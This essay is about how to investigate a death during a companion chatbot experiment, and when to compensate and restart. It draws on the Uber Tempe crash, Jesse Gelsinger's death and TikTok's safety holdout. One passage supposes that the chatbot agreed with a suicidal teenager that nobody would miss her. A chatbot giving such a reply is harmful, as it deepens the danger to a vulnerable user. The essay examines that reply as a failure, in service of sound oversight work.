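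> Someone who was using the new version of this chatbot has died. We don't know whether the chatbot played a part. We have stopped adding people to the test and moved teenagers back to the earlier version. Your past conversations are still here. If you are thinking about hurting yourself, please contact one of the people below, because the chatbot can't send help.

The company should adjust the message if it has also moved the adults. It would also want to warn the other teenagers' parents, but it never asked for their permission and has no way to reach most of them.

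## Investigating the cause and deciding whether to restart

Two weeks after the mother's message, the company running the companion chatbot has contained the immediate danger, and the review body has to choose an investigator. The company's engineers know the system best, and any investigator would need their help to reconstruct the girl's conversations. But they built the version under suspicion, their employer may face a lawsuit, and people tend to find the causes they know how to fix. The engineers would find it much easier to conclude that a safety filter missed certain phrases than that training a companion on users' ratings was a mistake.

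The review body isn't neutral either, because it allowed a test that included teenagers. The investigator should therefore come from outside both organizations and have the right to see the saved records, question staff and publish without the company's approval. The company can pay for the work, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The next day, the city's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault.

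The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and some road accidents, took 20 months to reach a fuller answer. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1975, so the board can criticize the officials who regulate transport. It can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. Companies may lend it engineers who understand the technology, but not lawyers or insurers, and the engineers take no part in the final analysis. Companies have less reason to hide their mistakes because claimants can't use the board's report in a lawsuit for damages, although claimants can use the facts its investigators collect.

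The investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept changing the classification. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the car's path. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless braking. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system Volvo had built into the car. In simulations Volvo ran for the inquiry, that system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations.

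The operator had been watching a television show on her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also asked why one distracted person had been the only protection. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and supervisors rarely checked the video that would have shown operators using their phones. The company had no safety division. The board listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. If Uber had investigated alone, it could have truthfully blamed the operator and stopped there, and it would have had no standing to blame Arizona.

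The board made six recommendations. It asked the federal road safety agency to require a safety assessment from every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test and to have independent experts judge the applications. It also asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, and asked an association of state vehicle agencies to spread the lessons.

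Uber changed a great deal, much of it before the board finished its investigation. It removed the one-second delay, restored Volvo's braking system and put two people in each car again. Governments did less: the federal agency left the assessments voluntary and in 2021 ordered companies to report crashes, from which regulators learn about harm only after it has happened. An investigator who cannot give orders depends on others to act, so a review body that commissions an inquiry should promise in advance to answer each recommendation in writing.

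### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a genetic disorder that prevents the liver from clearing ammonia from the blood. Diet and medicine controlled his condition. He volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania that was meant to test safety and was not expected to help him. On September 13, 1999, researchers infused a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene into his liver. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

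The researchers reported the death promptly and described it as unforeseeable. Jesse's father defended them for almost three months, until he heard federal officials discuss the trial at a public meeting. FDA inspectors had found that Jesse's ammonia level shortly before the infusion was above the limit for taking part. Several earlier participants had suffered liver damage serious enough that the researchers should have paused the trial and consulted the agency. Monkeys had died after receiving a related virus, and an early draft of the consent form mentioned this, but the form participants signed didn't. The researchers replied that the monkeys had received a different virus at a much higher dose. That may be a good scientific argument, but it isn't a reason to keep the deaths from participants, who could have judged for themselves.

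James Wilson, who directed the institute running the trial, had founded Genovo, a company that paid for part of the institute's work and had rights to its discoveries. He and the university both owned shares in Genovo. The consent form mentioned a financial interest but not its size. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, Wilson reportedly received shares worth $13.5 million. Nobody has shown that money influenced any particular decision, but someone with that much at stake was a poor choice to judge whether the earlier liver damage was a reason to stop the trial.

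The FDA halted the institute's trials in January 2000, and the university ended the institute's human research that year after an outside panel reviewed it. In 2005 the university and Wilson settled federal claims that researchers had misled regulators, without admitting wrongdoing. The university paid about $517,000, and Wilson accepted limits on his clinical research until 2010.

After the death, the National Institutes of Health also asked other researchers who used similar viruses for their records and learned of 691 serious adverse events, of which researchers had reported only 39 promptly. Anyone investigating a chatbot death should likewise ask for complaints about earlier versions, the company's unpublished test results, and similar cases at other companies that use the same underlying model.

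### TikTok's holdout group

In 2021 TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to stop filling people's feeds with one kind of upsetting video. It told the public that the change was meant to keep people from watching too much content that is harmless alone but "problematic if viewed in clusters," according to Engadget's *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* (2026). TikTok did not mention that it was withholding the change from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, to see how the safer feed affected use of the app.

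One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York. TikTok's system randomly assigned his account to the holdout group on January 25, 2022, and he died by suicide on February 18.

#### What the company found

TikTok reviewed Chase's account in March 2023, more than a year later, after journalists at Bloomberg Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety. The resulting 14-page document is under a court seal, but Bloomberg obtained it and published parts in August 2026. The fullest summary is The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*. The reviewers examined the 7,563 videos Chase saw in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes the company's rules allowed, such as sadness or mental health struggles, and almost 10% broke the rules.

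The reviewers wrote that the safeguard "did not take effect on this user by design." *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes them describing the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily users and other core metrics.

They recommended shrinking the holdout group to less than 1% of users and ending such tests after seven days instead of running them for up to a year. They acknowledged that a 1% group would still leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update. Compared with holding back 15 million people for a full year, the two changes would reduce the total time people spend without a safeguard by a factor of about 400. But the new limits suit commercial tests much better than safety tests, because a week is long enough to measure changes in how much people use an app but too short to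 learn whether a safeguard prevents a slow decline.

Neither recommendation would keep children out of these tests. A former leader of TikTok's safety staff, who said he hadn't known about the experiment, told Bloomberg that it should have excluded minors and suicide videos and that the holdout group was too big. TikTok did not respond directly to those points. It said that the test was routine, that it had since refined its testing, and that its "hearts break" for families who suffer such a loss.

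TikTok did not disclose the review. Its chief executive testified to Congress two weeks after the reviewers finished, and that May the company told Congress in written answers that it did not believe using the app had caused users to kill themselves. The answers did not mention the holdout. The review seems to have been competent, but the public learned of it only because lawyers had obtained it in litigation and a journalist had got hold of it.

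#### New York's "placebo" claims

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024 and amended the complaint in August 2026. The new parts became public on October 7 after a judge ordered them unsealed. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) describes the most serious addition, which concerns Algo Refresh, a tool that lets people reset their recommendations. The state alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of people who tried to use the tool, including children, a version that did nothing. According to the complaint, they believed it was working while TikTok compared their time in the app, and the advertising revenue they generated, with those of people who had the real tool.

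According to the complaint, a product manager objected in an internal chat that a placebo group "completely conflicts with" the feature's purpose of giving people control. People in a drug trial agree in advance that they may get a placebo. If the allegation is true, these users asked for help with their feeds, got a fake feature, and had no reason to look for help elsewhere. That would be worse than the original holdout, whose members had not asked for protection and then been deceived about getting it.

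TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. In a court filing, it confirmed running tests in which some people may continue "to receive the original experience," but denied that this makes the app less safe for them, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026). That denial is hard to reconcile with withholding a safeguard from some users, because if they were just as safe without it, the safeguard had no safety benefit. TikTok could defend its denial by publishing the comparison between the two groups.

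| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| TikTok deliberately withheld the safeguard from 10% of US users | TikTok's 2023 review, as reported by Bloomberg |
| Chase was in that group and his feed became highly repetitive | The same review |
| TikTok runs tests that leave some users on the original version | TikTok's court filing |
| Such tests make the app less safe for those users | New York alleges it and TikTok denies it |
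| Users got an Algo Refresh that didn't work | New York alleges it, quoting internal messages, and TikTok broadly denies the state's allegations |
| The missing safeguard caused Chase's death | Nobody has published a finding either way |

#### Who has investigated

Chase's parents sued in 2023. Their twelve claims included defective design and wrongful death (Goldman, *TikTok Defeats Lawsuit Over User’s Suicide*). Newsday reported that the judge dismissed the case under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post, and saw no need to decide whether the app had caused the death. The parents have appealed.

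New York's case against TikTok rests on consumer protection law, as *People v. TikTok Inc* (New York Supreme Court, 2026) explains. The state could therefore probably win by proving that TikTok misled people about safety, without proving that a test hurt anybody. Courts often review experiments that no board examined, as in the suits several states brought against OpenAI in 2026. They can force a company to produce documents, but they rule on the legal question, and a settlement may end the case before anyone establishes scientifically whether the experiment caused harm.

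Two senators have asked much better questions for an investigation. In a letter published by the US Senate (2026), they asked TikTok how many minors of each age were in each group, who approved withholding the safeguard, whether anyone assessed the risk beforehand, and what the company measured. They also asked for the differences between the groups, which would show whether the safeguard worked. But the letter has no subpoena power, so TikTok could decline to answer, as The Next Web pointed out in *Two senators give TikTok until 1 September to explain its safety test*.

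### A higher rate of harm and a single death

A suicide during an experiment is harder to attribute than the deaths in Tempe and Philadelphia, where nobody doubted the cause. A car hit Herzberg, and Gelsinger fell ill within a day of the infusion. Suicide has many causes, and most people who see sad videos or talk to a chatbot don't kill themselves. An investigator has to ask separately whether the experiment raised the rate of harm in the group and whether it caused this particular death.

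TikTok's reviewers studied one account, so they could establish what Chase saw but not what would have happened if he had been among the other 90%. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, which is highly critical of the company, accepts that users with the safeguard probably saw depressing videos too.

TikTok could have used the experiment to answer the first question, but apparently used it to study engagement. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so at that rate the 15 million people in the holdout would have about 2,100 such deaths a year. If the lack of the safeguard had raised that number by 10%, a comparison with the other 135 million users would have had about a 99% chance of detecting the increase. This assumes that the same people stayed in the holdout for a full year and that someone could match deaths to accounts, which would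 be difficult and require strict privacy protection.

#### The one-in-three calculation

Suppose the companion chatbot test had run for its full eight weeks, with 300 mental health emergencies on the new version and 200 on the old one. Let RR, the relative risk, be the rate of harm in the exposed group divided by the rate in the comparison group. The groups are the same size, so RR is 300/200, or 1.5. The share of emergencies in the exposed group that are due to the new version is

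(RR − 1) / RR = (1.5 − 1) / 1.5 = 1/3

Without the new version, the group would have had about 200 emergencies. It had 300, so about 100 of them, or a third, were extra. If an investigator picks one of the 300 people and knows nothing else about them, there is a one-in-three chance that the new version caused their emergency.

The investigator can be quite confident about the group. A difference of 100 is about 4.5 times the typical variation, far above the usual threshold of 1.96. But the records can't show which 100 people would have been all right. The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

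- **The groups were alike.** Random assignment makes this likely at the start, but not if distressed people later left one version more often than the other.
- **The company counted emergencies equally well in both groups.** Otherwise, some of the extra 100 may only reflect better reporting.
- **Chance played little part.** Allowing for it, RR could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.25 to 1.8, which puts the share between 20% and 44%.
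- **The new version didn't prevent any emergencies.** If it prevented 50 and caused 150, the total would still be 300, but it would have caused half of them.
- **It didn't merely change the timing.** Someone who would have had an emergency in week seven anyway might have had it in week three because of the new version. That person adds nothing to the difference between the groups.

The last two assumptions mean that one-third may be too low. If the comparison between the groups is sound, epidemiologists often treat the result of this formula as the minimum share of cases in which the exposure played some part.

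The person must also be typical of the group. The girl who died was 16, so the rate among teenagers is more relevant than the rate among everyone. If teenagers had 16 emergencies on the new version and 8 on the old one, the formula would give one-half. But with such small numbers, the true RR could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 4.7, so the investigator couldn't rule out that the new version made no difference to teenagers. Most emergencies also aren't deaths, and a version could affect deaths differently from other emergencies.

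#### Evidence about one person

The statistics are only a starting point, because an investigator usually knows much more about the person who died. Suppose the girl had no history of suicidal thoughts, her mood sank over three weeks of nightly conversations, and the chatbot agreed that nobody would miss her. An expert might judge this pattern five times as likely if the new version caused her death as if it didn't. The starting chance of one in three equals odds of 1 to 2. Multiplying by five gives odds of 5 to 2, or a 71% chance. Another expert could dispute the figure of five, so the report should give the reasons for it.

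Her diary might instead show that she had made a plan before the test began, which would make it less likely that the new version caused her death. A reply that encouraged her would still be a serious failure, whether or not it changed what happened.

Staff have already sent the girl's messages to saved copies of both versions. If the old version gave equally dangerous replies, the new version may have made no difference, and the investigator would have to ask whether the chatbot itself caused the harm.

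### Compensation

In a lawsuit, a claimant usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. If the only evidence is statistical, this requires an RR above 2, because the chance that the new version caused a given emergency, (RR − 1)/RR, is otherwise one-half or less. The next table compares that rule with paying everyone in proportion to this chance. It assumes 200 emergencies on the old version.

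| Emergencies on the new version | Chance the new version caused each | Number it caused | Full payments if the company pays only above 50% | Equivalent full payments if it pays in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 9% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 300 | 33% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 400 | 50% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 600 | 67% | 400 | 600 | 400 |

Under the first rule, a company could cause 200 emergencies and pay nothing, or cause 400 and pay for 600. Proportional payment gets the total right, but it underpays the people the new version harmed and gives some money to people it didn't harm. A British scheme for nuclear workers with cancer similarly pays part of the full amount if the chance that radiation caused the cancer is at least 20%, and all of it if the chance is at least 50%.

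Proportional payment makes most sense when nobody can tell the cases apart. If there is strong evidence about a particular person, as there may be for the girl, the company should compensate the family in full. It should also immediately pay for urgent needs such as treatment or a funeral, without waiting for a finding or asking the family to give up their right to sue.

American research rules don't guarantee compensation, because a consent form can say that none is available. A review body should therefore require insurance or a dedicated fund before the first person joins, since a startup whose only product has just failed may have no money to pay anyone.

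Large payments don't necessarily reach the people who were hurt. TikTok's September 2026 agreement to pay up to $300 million, for example, was with the state of Alabama. The families of Herzberg and Gelsinger settled privately for undisclosed amounts. Families may have good reasons to want privacy, but a company shouldn't make its payment conditional on their silence about the experiment.

### Publishing the findings

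The investigator should publish a short factual report within a couple of months and the full findings when they are ready. The NTSB published its preliminary report on the Tempe crash after about two months, long before it could assign a cause. Other developers could learn from that report that Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking.

A full report on the companion chatbot would describe the design of the test, the number of people and emergencies in each group, the warnings staff had received, how they responded, and the changes the investigator recommends. The family should read it first and decide how much of the girl's conversations, if any, to make public. Anonymous excerpts may be enough to show other companies how the chatbot failed.

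The company will probably object that publication gives evidence to the people suing it. The concern is legitimate, because no law protects its report from use in lawsuits as one protects the NTSB's, but a family that has lost a child needs the evidence more than the company needs secrecy. Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to leave something out, but the number of people hurt is rarely a trade secret. If the company insists on a deletion, the report should mark where it is and give the reason.

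### Conditions for restarting

The pressure to restart usually comes before the final report. Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh in December 2018, nine months after the crash and 11 months before the NTSB finished. It began with two people in each car, at low speeds and in good conditions. An experimenter can sometimes restart without a complete explanation, but then has to address every cause that remains plausible.

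Before the companion chatbot test restarts, the review body should have written evidence that all of these conditions hold:

1. **The question is still open.** If the new version had 300 emergencies against 200, the company already has its answer and may not expose more people to that version to get a more precise one.
2. **The investigator has found the probable cause, or the new design deals with each plausible one.** "We retrained the model" isn't enough, because retraining may have left the cause in place.
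3. **The fix works on the case that went wrong and on cases the engineers haven't seen.** Someone outside the product team should run both tests, using the saved version for comparison.
4. **The company would notice the same failure quickly.** In this case a mother had to report it. The company should plant similar conversations and show how long its staff take to find them.
5. **The company has corrected the failures of oversight.** If staff warned about the model and a manager overruled them, those staff now need the power to stop a release.
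6. **Participants know what happened and have agreed again.** Their earlier consent covered a test in which nobody was known to have died. Teenagers stay out unless a separate review admits them, with their parents' permission.
7. **Money is available for people who have been or will be harmed.** Outstanding claims shouldn't depend on the success of the restarted test.
8. **The test returns to an early stage.** Its count of safe conversations starts again at zero.
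9. **People with no stake in the product make the decision.** They record their reasons, any dissent, and the result that would end the test permanently.

Suppose instead that the eight-week totals were 205 and 200, and that both versions responded equally well when staff replayed the girl's messages. The difference between the groups could plausibly be anything from 34 fewer emergencies on the new version to 44 more. These results would leave a real question to study, though they wouldn't show that the new version was safe. The review body could allow a new test with consenting adults if the other conditions held. It should also ask the investigator to examine the old version, which 8 million people outside the test were using the whole time.
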